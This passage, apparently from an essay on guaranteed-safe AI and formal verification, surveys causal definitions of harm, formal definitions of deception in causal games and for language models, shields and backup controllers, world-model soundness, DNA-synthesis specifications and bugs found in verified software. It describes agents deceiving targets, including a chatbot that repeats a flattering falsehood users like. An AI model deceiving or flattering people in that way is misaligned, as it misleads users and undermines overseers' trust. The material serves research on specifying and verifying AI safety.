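The patients and the drugs are the same in every row. Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default. They treat the default as part of the question, just as researchers running a drug trial have to specify what the control group receives.

That answer is reasonable in medicine, where people already argue about control groups and usually settle on one. It helps much less with a general assistant. An assistant that ignores a question about chest pains harms nobody if the default is to say nothing, but if the default is a good doctor's advice, the assistant harms every user it advises less well than a good doctor would, including those who have no doctor.

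Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being, *d*, instead of a default action. (Halpern also co-wrote the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI.) On their definition, an event *X* = *x* harms a person if the actual outcome *o* meets two conditions:

1. It is worse than the default: $u(o) < d$.
2. There is an alternative $x'$ and a better outcome $o'$ such that *X* = *x* rather than $x'$ caused *o* rather than $o'$.

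This definition depends on what "caused" means. In one example, Batman has a fatal heart attack a millisecond before he is hit by a cannonball that would have killed him anyway. If we only compare what happened with what would have happened without the heart attack, the heart attack was harmless, since he would have died either way. Beckers and colleagues allow some facts to stay as they actually were while the event changes. If we hold fixed that the cannonball didn't kill him (he was already dead) and remove the heart attack, he lives. So the heart attack caused his death and harmed him.

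Beckers, Chockler and Halpern return to the two treatments in a companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022). They take being cured as the default and compare each treatment with every alternative. B then harms all 20 patients who die under it, including the 10 whom the disease would have killed, because B itself kills them. A harms the 16 patients who die under it but would have survived under B. They object to "no treatment" as a default because it implies that a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody.

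One definition therefore gives 0 harmed patients per 100 for A and 10 for B, and the other gives 16 and 20. A is less harmful than B under both definitions, which is enough to choose between the two but not enough for a safety specification with a threshold. If a regulator allowed harm to at most 5 per cent of patients, A would pass under the first definition and fail under the second.

Beckers and colleagues accept that the default depends on context. Leaving no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters live partly on tips, but not in much of Europe. The causal structure and the utilities can be identical in both cases, so that only the default *d* differs. They call this flexibility a feature because it shows what people disagree about when they disagree about harm.

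Their example of a self-driving car shows how far this helps. The car detects a stationary vehicle that it will hit in 8 seconds. That is too soon for its standard procedure, which gives the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, so it steers into a safety fence and injures him. Suppose that avoiding injury is worth 1, hitting the fence 0.5 and hitting the vehicle 0. If the car could only steer into the fence or do nothing, it harmed Bob, but Beckers and colleagues don't count this as "strict" harm because the alternative was worse. Bob says he could have avoided both obstacles if the car had alerted him. If alerting him is included as a third option, with an outcome worth 1, the car strictly harmed him. The analysis isn't meant to settle the dispute. A court might still find it useful, but a verifier has to know before the car is sold whether alerting the driver is an option.

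### Counterexamples and large numbers of people

The two groups have also found counterexamples to each other's definitions. In one from Richens and colleagues, a soldier is drowning and his officer decides not to swim out to him. An enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier. If the officer had tried to rescue him, a second sharpshooter would have killed him instead. Nothing the officer did could have saved the soldier, yet on the rival definition the officer harmed him. (Hold fixed that the second sharpshooter didn't fire, and the rescue succeeds.)

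Beckers and colleagues describe an opposite case, in which a doctor prescribes the standard drug and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. If the standard drug is the default, the formula compares the drug with itself and gives a result of no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline, not a moral norm, and that the natural baseline here is no drug. On this view, a person who understands the question can always pick a sensible baseline. Somebody would have to pick one in advance for every kind of case a verifier handles, because the verifier can't do it itself.

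Specifying the default is sometimes not enough to determine whether someone was harmed. In one story, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents a better thief from taking $2. In another, Alice shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. Richens and colleagues give both stories the same causal diagram, but most people would say that Alice harmed Bob and perhaps not the captive. The formula can give either answer, depending on whether a person chooses to include effects that run through the behaviour of the other thief or the torturer.

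Measuring the harm from an AI system that affects many people requires a way to add up individual harms. *Quantifying Harm* compares two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. In one, the victims are chosen at random, and in the other they all belong to the same poor minority. The total harm is equal, but most people would find the second policy much worse. Beckers and colleagues suggest adding a penalty when the average harm in a group exceeds the population average by a set amount. Someone must still choose the groups, the threshold and the size of the penalty.

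A regulator could fix all of these inputs for a single medical device. Given a causal model, "At most one patient in a thousand dies who would have lived on the standard treatment" is a formal specification of a limit on harm, so harm can sometimes be stated mathematically. But nobody has produced a set of inputs for a system that does everything from tax returns to marriage advice.

### Deception as an intended false belief

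Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues defined deception in 2023 for structural causal games. Such a game is a diagram of variables with arrows for causal influence. Some variables are matters of chance, some are the agents' decisions, and some are their pay-offs. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition and build a checker for it. An agent *S* deceives a target *T* about a proposition φ if:

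1. *S* intentionally causes *T*'s decision;
2. *T* believes φ, and φ is false;
3. *S* does not believe φ.

Belief and intention here refer only to behaviour, not to states of mind. An agent *believes* φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. It *intends* an outcome if the outcome is a sufficient reason for choosing its policy over some alternative. The agent meets this condition if it would be willing to switch to the alternative were the outcome guaranteed either way.

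In their first game, *S* is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only *S* knows which. *S* defends or retreats, and *T* sees this before deciding whether to attack. *T* wants to attack only if *S* is weak. *S* gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

The best policy for *S* is always to defend. *T* learns nothing from this, assumes that *S* is probably strong, and attacks only if *S* retreats. A weak *S* thus gets 2 points by defending, and would get 1 by retreating. This is deception on all three counts:

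- If *T* were certain not to attack, a weak *S* would get 3 points by retreating and only 2 by defending, so it would switch. It therefore intends to stop *T* from attacking.
- *T* holds off, as it would if it had seen that *S* was strong, and would have attacked if it had seen that *S* was weak. *T* therefore believes that *S* is strong, which is false.
- *S* defends whatever its type, so by the behavioural test it has no belief about its own strength. In particular, it doesn't believe that it is strong.

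The last verdict is a little odd, since *S* has just observed that it is weak. But the definition requires only the absence of a belief, so it would also cover someone who makes things up without caring whether they are true.

In a small game, deception can be defined formally, and a verifier can always decide whether a policy is deceptive. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that tests a policy for deception in every possible setting of the game. They used it as a shield during training, so the agent started with a policy known to be safe and adopted a better one only if the program found no deception in it. In both of their games, the agent learned the best honest policy.

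They acknowledge that the games are very simple, with one round and a target whose policy never changes, and that testing every setting might become intractable in larger games. The war game has two settings and the other game has six. A real conversation poses another difficulty. The game's code specifies what the target would have done if it had known the truth, but in a conversation the target is a person, and the program would need that information about her to determine what she believes.

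### Reading belief and intention off a network

The same behavioural test may be unreliable on a language model, because the model can respond as if a statement were true without accepting it. A researcher could tell the model that φ is true, then that φ is false, and see which reply resembles what it does when told neither.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts a pragmatic view from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, on which a system has a belief to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by assuming that it does. This view is hard to apply to language models because they play roles and a prompt can change what they seem to believe. Whether a false statement is strategic or just a reflex also depends on what the model believes, which is itself hard to determine.

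A stricter view is that a network believes a proposition only if some structure inside it represents that proposition. If researchers found a direction in the network's internal numbers that tracked whether it took φ to be true, they could write "the network believes φ" as an inequality, a formal statement well suited to a verifier. Whether the inequality measures belief would still be an empirical question that a proof couldn't settle. Dalrymple and colleagues raise the same difficulty about a chatbot that must never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. Verifying this would require a reliable way to extract beliefs, which is hard with a black box.

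Intention is difficult to define even in theory. An earlier definition, by Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, fails in an example from *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024). In the example, an algorithm can influence whether a user watches something but not whether the user falls asleep, and the algorithm does best when the user falls asleep. The earlier definition implies that the algorithm intends the user to watch only in the cases where the user does fall asleep. The paper's own definition avoids this by basing intention on which outcomes gave the algorithm a reason to choose its policy.

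The causal-game framework treats a system as an agent if it would adapt its policy when its actions had different effects. A trained network's weights are fixed, so it can adapt only if someone retrains it or describes the new situation in the prompt. Retraining would show what behaviour training tends to produce, and prompting would show how this network responds to descriptions, but neither is obviously the same as the intention behind a given sentence.

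Several later definitions leave intention out for this reason. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) defines deception as misrepresentation that can influence the recipient's behaviour, typically to the deceiver's benefit, and explains that the field can't yet say whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models. Researchers who study deception in animals take much the same approach. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) identifies deception by false beliefs in the receiver and a benefit to the system, whatever goes on inside the system.

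Suppose a chatbot tells a user that people use only a tenth of their brains, because its training text often repeated this and users tended to like the answer. The survey's definition would probably count this as deception. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) would count it only if the model considered the claim false, since its definition requires a deliberate attempt to deceive. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which warns against reading too much into the behaviour of AI systems, also requires evidence that the model keeps an accurate internal picture of the facts. Someone who makes things up without caring about the truth can be deceiving others under Ward's definition, but not under this stricter one.

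*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues for separating the question of whether an output does harm from the question of whether deception produced it. A model may repeat a misconception simply because training made the false words likely. The false statement can still do damage, but it isn't enough to establish that the model was being deceptive.

A definition of deception that leaves out intention can also be too broad. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) defines a "deceptive algorithm" as one whose operation causes someone to accept a false proposition, and which doesn't itself operate as though the proposition were true. A weather app whose display has frozen on "dry" seems to qualify, because it makes people believe the weather is dry when it isn't, and nothing in its operation depends on whether the weather is dry.

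Both kinds of definition cause problems for a safety specification. If deception is defined without intention, the verifier doesn't have to work out what the network intends, but the specification forbids honest mistakes, which no assistant can promise never to make. Including intention would allow those mistakes, but it requires a test for intention that nobody yet has for a large network. Under either definition, checking for false sentences isn't enough. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that jokes and novels contain falsehoods that aren't lies, while a footballer's feint deceives without words.

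### Rules that are stricter than necessary

Perhaps nobody needs a full definition, because a rule can be enough for safety without describing safety exactly. For example, a heater that must keep a room between 18 and 24 degrees will not give anyone heatstroke, even if the engineer never defines heatstroke. That temperature requirement is a formal specification. Dalrymple and colleagues rate specifications from 0 (none) to 7 (everything people might want, in every context), and they place hand-written rules for limited properties at level 3.

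Ammann has suggested a biological example that doesn't require a definition of disease. To make sure that a virus can't infect people, one could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. The rule would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to get into cells to work.

It sometimes helps to state the rule for the whole system rather than for each part. Nobody can define what a pedestrian looks like in pixels, so the part of a self-driving car that recognises pedestrians has no formal specification. But an engineer can still specify that the car must not hit a pedestrian, as long as the world model contains pedestrians.

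Sahbane and colleagues also tested a strict rule of this kind for deception. They trained *S* as though its signals had no influence on *T*. An agent trained this way has no reason to deceive, but it also has no reason to teach or persuade. In their second game, *S* could earn points only by influencing *T*'s decision, honestly or not, and it learned nothing under this rule.

Ammann's less drastic proposal is to require a proof that the AI's answer is correct and that no other answer is. The AI can then choose only between giving the answer and withholding it, which leaves it at most one bit of information with which to manipulate anybody. No one has to define manipulation. This could work for a question with a single numerical answer, but not for a task like writing a letter of condolence, which has no uniquely correct answer.

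Proving that a strict rule prevents harm would require a formal definition of harm, which the rule was supposed to replace. A person therefore has to judge whether the rule is strict enough. If following the rule is safe only in ordinary circumstances, a capable system may find other circumstances in which it can follow the rule and still cause harm. Still, a person can examine one short rule about temperatures much more easily than everything a network might do.

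### A backup controller

Engineers can also reduce what they have to prove by letting an untrusted main controller run the system while a simple, trusted backup stands by. They prove only that each of the main controller's actions leaves the system in a state from which the backup can keep it safe, not that the main controller behaves well.

Take a heater that stays warm after it goes off, so that the room may rise by one more degree in total before it cools. The limit is 50 degrees, and the backup just switches the heater off. From any temperature below 49, the backup can keep the room below 50. Suppose that the room can warm by at most 2 degrees per step, whatever the main controller does. Then the rule is:

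- Below 47 degrees, let the main controller do as it likes. The next temperature will be below 49, so the backup can still take over.
- At 47 degrees or more, hand over to the backup until the room has cooled.

This works for a main controller of any size, and the proof about it needs to cover only the next step or two. Ammann stresses that advantage, since models tend to fail at long-term predictions. The specification is as formal as the strict rules were.

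But someone still had to specify the 50 degrees. A backup reduces what has to be proved about the main controller, but it doesn't help decide which states are unacceptable. It also needs a safe state to return to. A power grid usually has one, but there is none for a user who has already swallowed harmful pills that an assistant recommended. Similarly, a correction may reach the victim of a deception only after they have signed the contract.

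### Learned specifications

Christiano's suggestion in 2018 was to let a model of a trusted overseer serve as the specification. Call the model *J* and the system *N*. The property to prove is

$$J(x, N(x)) = \text{acceptable} \quad \text{for every input } x$$

*J* can be very slow, because nobody has to run it once *N* is in use. Verification would in effect turn a slow, reliable judge into a fast, reliable system. Christiano acknowledged that this moves the problem to the model of the overseer. He hoped to build that model in stages, starting with a trusted model that handles a small range of questions and using it to build a more capable one.

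*J* is a formal specification in one sense, since a network with fixed weights is a mathematical function and a program can compute whether an answer passes. But no one has written down what the function means. If *J* makes mistakes like the classifier that took a sloth for a race car, the proof guarantees only that *N* satisfies *J*, even where *J* is wrong. Training *N* to satisfy *J* may even steer it towards those mistakes. The proof problem also remains, and it now involves two large networks instead of one.

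Dalrymple and colleagues describe a more general obstacle to learning people's preferences from their behaviour. Most kinds of data, even in infinite amounts, fit several different reward functions (numerical scores for how good each result is). The methods also depend heavily on assumptions about how people's choices reflect their preferences. Dalrymple and colleagues see more promise in a mixed approach, which they put at level 4, in which people write the main formula in logic and neural networks define only a few of its terms. An engineer could then at least read the formula and test each network separately.

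Yoshua Bengio, another co-author of the 2024 paper, has an approach that gives up on a fixed verdict. A network learns which theories about the world fit the data and how much weight each deserves, and then estimates the probability that an action will cause harm:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, D) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid D)\, P(\text{harm} \mid a, \theta)$$

Here *D* is the data and each θ is a theory. Suppose one theory has a weight of 0.9 and implies that an action carries a 0.1 per cent risk, while another has a weight of 0.1 and implies a 20 per cent risk. The weighted average is about 2.1 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the theory that is probably wrong. A system that blocks anything above 1 per cent would block this action. That seems right, because the less likely theory is still a serious possibility.

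The formula is mathematical, but the meaning of "harm" in it depends on the theories and the data. If people label the data inconsistently, the network will estimate the probability that people would apply the label. A gatekeeper can use that estimate, but it doesn't formally specify harm as the two 2022 definitions do. The definition of guaranteed safe AI allows estimates that converge, but Dalrymple and colleagues also write that strong guarantees need a verifier that can give a bound on its error after a finite time, which convergence alone doesn't provide.

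### Is there a limit in principle?

In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) argues from information theory that any specification of an external, ambiguous concept like "harm" is "necessarily incomplete". Young also reports a proof that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" (roughly, a system checking the meaning of its own behaviour) are NP-complete.

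The second result is about the worst case, like the results on verifying neural networks, and may or may not affect the cases that matter. The first assumes that the concept is ambiguous and that its meaning lies outside the system. A list of forbidden DNA sequences is neither ambiguous nor open-ended, so the first result doesn't apply to it. It also doesn't apply to the treatment example once someone has chosen the utilities and the default, because the rest is arithmetic. It could still apply to what people ordinarily mean by harm.

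An incomplete specification can still be safe. People disagree about whether some borderline cases are harmful, such as a doctor ending the life of a patient in great pain. A specification doesn't have to settle these cases if it can forbid them all. Its definition of harm will then be wrong, but only because it includes some harmless actions. How much this matters depends on how much useful behaviour lies near the border. For a DNA synthesiser, it may be a few gene therapies. For an assistant that gives medical, legal or personal advice, it is much of the useful behaviour, and forbidding all of it would leave little worth deploying.

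Young hasn't given up on guarantees and works on safety bounds that are enforced physically, whatever state the software is in. These bounds would also be strict rules about things that are easy to define.

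## Does a proof about a model tell us about the world?

A physical limit, such as a maximum temperature, is easy to define, but a proof that a machine will stay within it still relies on a model of the machine and its surroundings. In 2024, Andrew Dickson argued on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, that such models won't be good enough for the dangers people most want to rule out. Omohundro replied there at length.

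### A verified lander and an unverified landing

Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to verify that bugs in the lander's software would not make it fail. Their proof did not cover the descent through the atmosphere, or even a short circuit in the lander's computer. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would cut the failure rate from about 50 to 40 per cent.

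Dickson thinks this reduction is well worth having, but he objects to claims that proofs could also cover what happens in the physical world. A proof derives some symbols from others, so somebody first has to turn the virus or the city street into symbols. He doubts that chemistry or biology has complete rules for doing so. Omohundro replied that physicists do have complete laws for everything at everyday energies. Even if he is right, nobody can use those laws to compute what a human cell will do. Engineers use simpler models fitted to experiments, and a proof would depend on those models.

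Dickson also doubts that anyone could collect the data. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Mapping a whole brain at that resolution would produce about 1.4 million petabytes. He expected AI to help with proofs, which it since has, but not to help much with models until it was too late. He also asks how a buyer would know that a machine matches the one in the proof and has no hidden back door or faulty wire. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine at all.

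One commenter raised a related objection that doesn't involve physics. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at the same time. But if the program sends requests to other people's computers, an ordinary-looking series of them could trigger an unknown fault in an old database server. To rule this out, the proof would have to include every such server, with all its undiscovered bugs. A program that never sends anything would avoid this risk, but it wouldn't be very useful.

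Omohundro would deal with this by verifying the server. If someone has proved that the server handles every possible request correctly, visitors have no hidden fault to trigger. This works for that server, but every other system the program can reach would need the same kind of proof. The approach also works only for things people can redesign, which excludes the human body.

### What a sound model has to get right

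Ammann accepts that no model matches the world perfectly. She answers that it only has to be sound, which is a much weaker requirement than being exact. Let *R*(*s*, *a*) be the set of states that can really follow when the system takes action *a* in state *s*, and let *M*(*s*, *a*) be the set that the model allows. The model is a sound overapproximation if

$$R(s,a) \subseteq M(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

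Suppose a verifier has proved that no sequence of steps in the model leads from the starting state to an unsafe one. The model allows every real step, so every real sequence is also in the model, and none leads to an unsafe state. This holds even if the model also allows thousands of sequences that could never happen.

Ammann's models can also assign probabilities to some events and leave others unspecified. Suppose a backup pump fails on at most one day in 1,000, and nobody knows how often the main pump fails. The model can allow the main pump's daily probability of failure to be anything from 0 to 1. Even if the main pump fails every day, both pumps fail together on at most one day in 1,000.

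This largely answers Dickson's objection about data, at least for simple machines. The heater, for example, may warm a room by at most 2 degrees per step. If a step is one minute, a 2-kilowatt heater gives off 120 kilojoules per step. A room with 50 cubic metres of air needs about 60 kilojoules to warm by one degree, even if the walls and furniture absorb nothing, so the temperature rises by about 2 degrees at most. Nobody has to know where any air molecule is to work this out. Omohundro made the same point about a weight on a spring, whose energy limits how far it can ever swing, so nobody has to simulate its motion.

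The heater's limit assumes that the room has no other source of heat. If sunlight also heated the room, Ammann's monitor should detect the violation and switch to the backup controller.

Some of Ammann's evidence is weaker. One example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned entirely in simulation. The hardest thing to model was the soft rubber of the bat, which the researchers approximated with three imaginary springs. Ammann acknowledges that this approximation has no certified limit on its error. An error would also do little harm, since the robot would only lose a point. The robot shows that a rough model can be useful, but not that anyone can make a rough model sound.

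Omohundro's favourite example is bridges. Engineers have built about five million of them by following precise rules, and they rarely fall down. He wants to write those rules in Lean, so that anyone could check a proof that an AI's design follows them. One critic replied that the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could probably make that happen while satisfying every rule. A safety proof for an untrusted AI has to allow for such a designer, so a rule that has worked for centuries of honest engineering may still be unsound. Omohundro agreed that today's practices would probably not withstand a powerful adversary, and he wants models that cover more of the physics.

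Attackers have exploited the gap between a model and the hardware. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program repeatedly reads some cells of a memory chip until bits in neighbouring cells flip. Most proofs about software assume that memory keeps whatever the program stores there, so such a proof can be valid even while an attacker changes the data.

### When caution forbids everything

A cautious engineer can make a model sound by letting it allow more, but this has a cost. Let *S* be the set of safe states. In state *s*, the verifier can approve these actions:

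$$A_M(s) = \{\, a : M(s,a) \subseteq S \,\}$$

If the engineer enlarges the model to be more cautious, each set *M*(*s*, *a*) stays the same or grows. Some sets may then no longer fit inside *S*, so the verifier may approve fewer actions but never more. In the extreme case, a model that allows anything to happen after any action is certainly sound, but the verifier can't approve any action.

For the heater, suppose the room must stay at 49 degrees or less, and the engineer knows only that the heater adds at most *r* degrees per step. The controller may then heat only when the room is at 49 − *r* degrees or less. If *r* is 2, it can heat whenever the room is at 47 degrees or less. If *r* is 35, the model is still sound, but the heater does nothing until the room has cooled to 14.

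Measurements alone can't reduce *r* safely. A thousand tests in which the room never warmed by more than 1.9 degrees don't prove that it can't warm by 2.1. The engineer needs a reason why a larger rise is impossible, such as the calculation from the heater's power. Engineers have many such reasons for heat, current and steel, but nobody has one for what a person might do after reading a message. If a model allows the reader to do anything, no message can be proved safe.

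The problem gets worse over time in systems where small errors grow quickly. If an error doubles at each step, an uncertainty of a thousandth of a degree becomes more than one degree after ten steps and more than 1,000 degrees after twenty. Frequent measurements help because the verifier can start again from the latest reading. So a sound model is useful when the uncertainty that builds up between measurements is small compared with how far the system is from an unsafe state.

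Ammann draws the boundary in roughly the same place. She recommends the approach for non-chaotic domains that scientists understand well. She excludes problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their actions average out. For example, an electricity company can predict the total demand of a million households fairly well, but not when any one of them will boil a kettle.

Another way to keep a model both sound and tight is to change the machine to fit it. NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre where seL4 began, presented a proof that information moves through that system's core only where the stated policy permits. The proof held only if devices such as disks and network cards could not write directly to memory or interrupt the processor when they finished. Ordinary computers rely on both features for speed. Losing them may be acceptable in a military or medical device,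 but few people would want a laptop without them.

### Three specifications for a DNA synthesiser

A DNA synthesiser builds a strand of DNA from a typed-in sequence. Advocates of proof often cite it as a machine worth securing and critics often call it an absurd target, but the two groups are frequently talking about different specifications.

The most ambitious claim to prove is "this sequence is harmless to humans". Tegmark and Omohundro describe a terrorist group that asks an AI to design a deadly virus and then hires a laboratory to make it. Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs to stop the plan at every stage. The AI would produce only designs that are provably safe for humans, and synthesis machines "would not operate without a proof of safety". Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a similar but weaker proof that the risk of harmful uses stays below a conservative bound.

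Dickson's critique is a strong objection to this version. He thinks the only way to predict precisely how a new virus would affect people is to simulate it inside a whole human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple cell's life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

He assumes that the proof needs a precise prediction, which Ammann denies. But even a rough model would have to be sound about everything the body might do in response to any molecule. It would also need a definition of harm. Some dangerous sequences don't act on the human body at all, such as the genome of a plant disease that destroys the wheat harvest.

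Settling for a probability doesn't make this much easier. If a machine fills 1,000 orders a year from people who want pathogens, a guarantee of at most a 1 per cent risk per order would still allow ten of them to succeed each year on average. A guarantee of one in a billion would be valuable, but Dickson suspects that even a weak guarantee would need almost as detailed a model as a strong one, because both require working out what the sequence does.

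Ammann's rule about viruses is a narrower specification: "no protein of this virus lets it enter a human cell". For each pairing of a viral protein with a human cell-surface protein, a verifier would model what happens in a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If a virus has 10 proteins and human cells have 3,000 different surface proteins, the verifier would have 30,000 small problems to solve instead of one enormous one.

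This needs much less biology, but the biology still has to be right in every case. A neural network that predicts which proteins bind to each other gives a best guess, whereas soundness requires never clearing a pair that binds. Checking pairs may not be enough either, since herpes viruses use several proteins together to enter cells. The rule also covers only viruses, so it doesn't apply to a gene for a toxin that bacteria could produce, or to DNA that someone inserts directly into human cells, which is one of Dickson's examples.

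Ammann's rule blocks useful gene therapies. In the longer term, she would allow some of them by building up a store of antibodies. Laboratories could then make a risky protein if doctors already had an antibody against it, and monitoring systems would look for outbreaks. She says this is too hard for current technology.

The most modest specification is "this machine makes only sequences on an approved list". Omohundro says this is what he and Tegmark meant. A biosafety board would approve a sequence by adding a digital signature, a code that only the board can produce but any machine can check. The synthesiser would not make any sequence without a signature. If someone tampered with the synthesiser, sensors would detect it and erase the secret keys the machine needs to operate.

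The proof then contains no biology. The world-model problem remains, but it now concerns sensors, chips and casings. Dickson's question about whether the machine on the bench matches the proof applies fully here, though engineers know far more about chips than about immune systems. The board still has to know the biology, including what someone could build in an ordinary laboratory by joining approved pieces.

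| Specification | Who defends it | Biology the proof needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless to humans | Tegmark and Omohundro, in their 2023 paper | Any effect on the whole body, over years | Nobody has a sound model that is tight enough |
| No viral entry into human cells | Ammann | How each viral protein interacts with human cells | Blocks gene therapies and misses other dangers |
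| Approved list only | Omohundro, in his replies | None | The board must judge every new sequence |

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a list of forbidden sequences, which needs no biology in the proof either. A strand of just 100 letters has $4^{100}$ possible sequences, or about $10^{60}$, so any list covers almost none of them. A forbidden list allows all the rest, including every pathogen that nobody has thought of yet. Blocking the rest, as an approved list does, is safe but means that researchers need permission for anything new.

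Some of Dickson's critics complained that he had attacked a proposal nobody was making. That isn't quite fair, given what Tegmark and Omohundro wrote. But his argument about simulating bodies doesn't apply to the approved list, which itself doesn't support the larger claim that an AI could prove a new molecule safe.

### Where verified software has failed

Programmers can know a program's surroundings much better than biologists know a cell, so verified software is a relatively easy test of whether models match reality. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that keep data consistent across several servers. All three came with machine-checked proofs. The researchers found 16 bugs, in these places:

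| Where the fault lay | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Specification | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

Most of the 11 bugs in the connecting code came from false assumptions about the environment the systems ran in. The programmers of one system assumed that reading from a network connection always returns a whole request, so the server crashed when only part of a request had arrived. The programmers of another assumed that the network never loses or repeats a message, but they used a method of sending messages that can do both. A repeated old message could then overwrite newer data. In two cases, a fault in the tools could make them report that an incorrect program had passed.

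The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for faults in the verified protocols, which are hard to get right. They found none, although mature unverified systems had many known bugs of that kind. In this small sample of three research prototypes, the proofs eliminated the faults they covered, and most of the remaining faults were cases of the world-model problem.

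The developers of seL4 try to prevent such surprises by publishing their assumptions. Their list, *What the Proofs Assume*, includes the correctness of about 340 lines of hand-written low-level code on one type of processor, the correctness of about 1,200 lines of startup code, and hardware that works as the model predicts. The proof that secrets don't leak assumes that the model includes every channel through which information could escape. The developers write that they know this is false, because a program can sometimes learn a secret by measuring how long an operation takes. They also warn that there are "no absolute guarantees about the physical world". For example, a cosmic ray can break the assumptions by flipping a bit in memory.

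Ammann's argument for explicit assumptions works well for seL4. An outsider who distrusts the kernel can examine a short list of assumptions instead of reading all the code. The list is short partly because people designed the computer, and no comparable list exists for a cell or a crowd.

The same pattern has appeared in verified programs written by AI agents. Ten agents built lean-zip, a program that compresses files, and proved in Lean that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an April 2026 test in which a Claude agent attacked lean-zip without being told that the code was verified. The agent ran the program on more than 105 million inputs and found no memory faults in the verified code.

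It did find two faults elsewhere. One was in the unverified code that reads archive files. A 156-byte file could be labelled as containing several exabytes of data, and the program crashed when it tried to reserve that much memory.

The other was in Lean's runtime, the software every Lean program needs to run. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + *n* bytes of memory. If *n* was $2^{64} - 1$, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wrapped around to 23, like a car's mileage counter. The program could then write far beyond the 23 bytes reserved for it. A proof about lean-zip could not reveal this, because the proof assumed that the runtime worked.

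A dispute over encryption software in early 2026 was less friendly. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) reported 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two libraries whose developer, Cryspen, uses formal verification. Nine were in code without proofs, including one that mixed up byte order between versions for different processors and caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

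Cryspen answered that nobody had found a bug in its verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", disputes that. Neither side is a neutral judge, since Kobeissi works for Symbolic Software, which says that Cryspen blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes. They do agree that much of what users run lies outside the proofs. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* says that HACL*, an older verified library, has had several bugs in nine years of use. HACL* has 245,000 lines of verified source.

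In *Verification Facade* (2026), Kobeissi examined how programs are translated into a form a prover can handle. The tool Hax translates Rust code into F*, a language for proofs, in 35 stages. If a stage changes the meaning of the code, the proof is about a slightly different program from the one that runs. Kobeissi reports three kinds of mismatch between the two. So the world-model problem can arise even when the "world" is a piece of code.

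Bugs like these are often easy to find once someone looks in the right place. Fonseca and colleagues found that the faulty connecting code, specifications and tools typically amounted to only a few hundred lines. Their tool for testing those parts detects 13 of the 16 bugs. For software, at least, testing the assumptions and proving the rest seems to work better than testing or proof alone.

### The unpickable lock

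Software cases can't show whether proofs work for physical objects that somebody is trying to defeat. In the summer of 2024, Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber published a list of projects that might show they do. One was the provably unpickable mechanical lock that Hatfield-Dodds called a "compact crux". AI systems would help design it, and simulations would cover the ways of picking it.

Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet that nobody would attempt this, or that the attempt would fail. Goldhaber agreed that the lock felt like a compact crux "for many parts of the agenda". Neither explained at length why. A lock is small and cheap, and its purpose seems clear. But a proof about it needs a sound model of metal parts under attack, and lock-pickers would gladly test the result.

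They agreed on a bet of $10,000 from Hatfield-Dodds against $1,000 from Goldhaber, with these terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if nobody has produced a formally verified design that rules out mechanical picking, or if fewer than three consistent copies of the lock exist.
- If the lock does exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick it. Goldhaber wins if credible attempts fail, for example in an open contest at Defcon, a large hacker conference. Hatfield-Dodds wins if one succeeds.
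- If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone built the locks, each gives half of his stake to charity.

The design must allow at least 1,000 different keys, and the lock-pickers must be able to study it in advance. The team that runs LessWrong would settle any dispute.

The hardest term to agree on was "pick". One commenter asked whether a custom-built device would count if it opened the lock in an unexpected way without damaging it. Stealing the key from Hatfield-Dodds presumably would not count. Another commenter answered that any definition would have holes nobody had anticipated, and that finding a good one was much of what the bet was meant to test. On this view, settling the definition first would have done some of Goldhaber's work for him. The parties to the bet left the arbiters to judge whether the definition in the proof was adequate.

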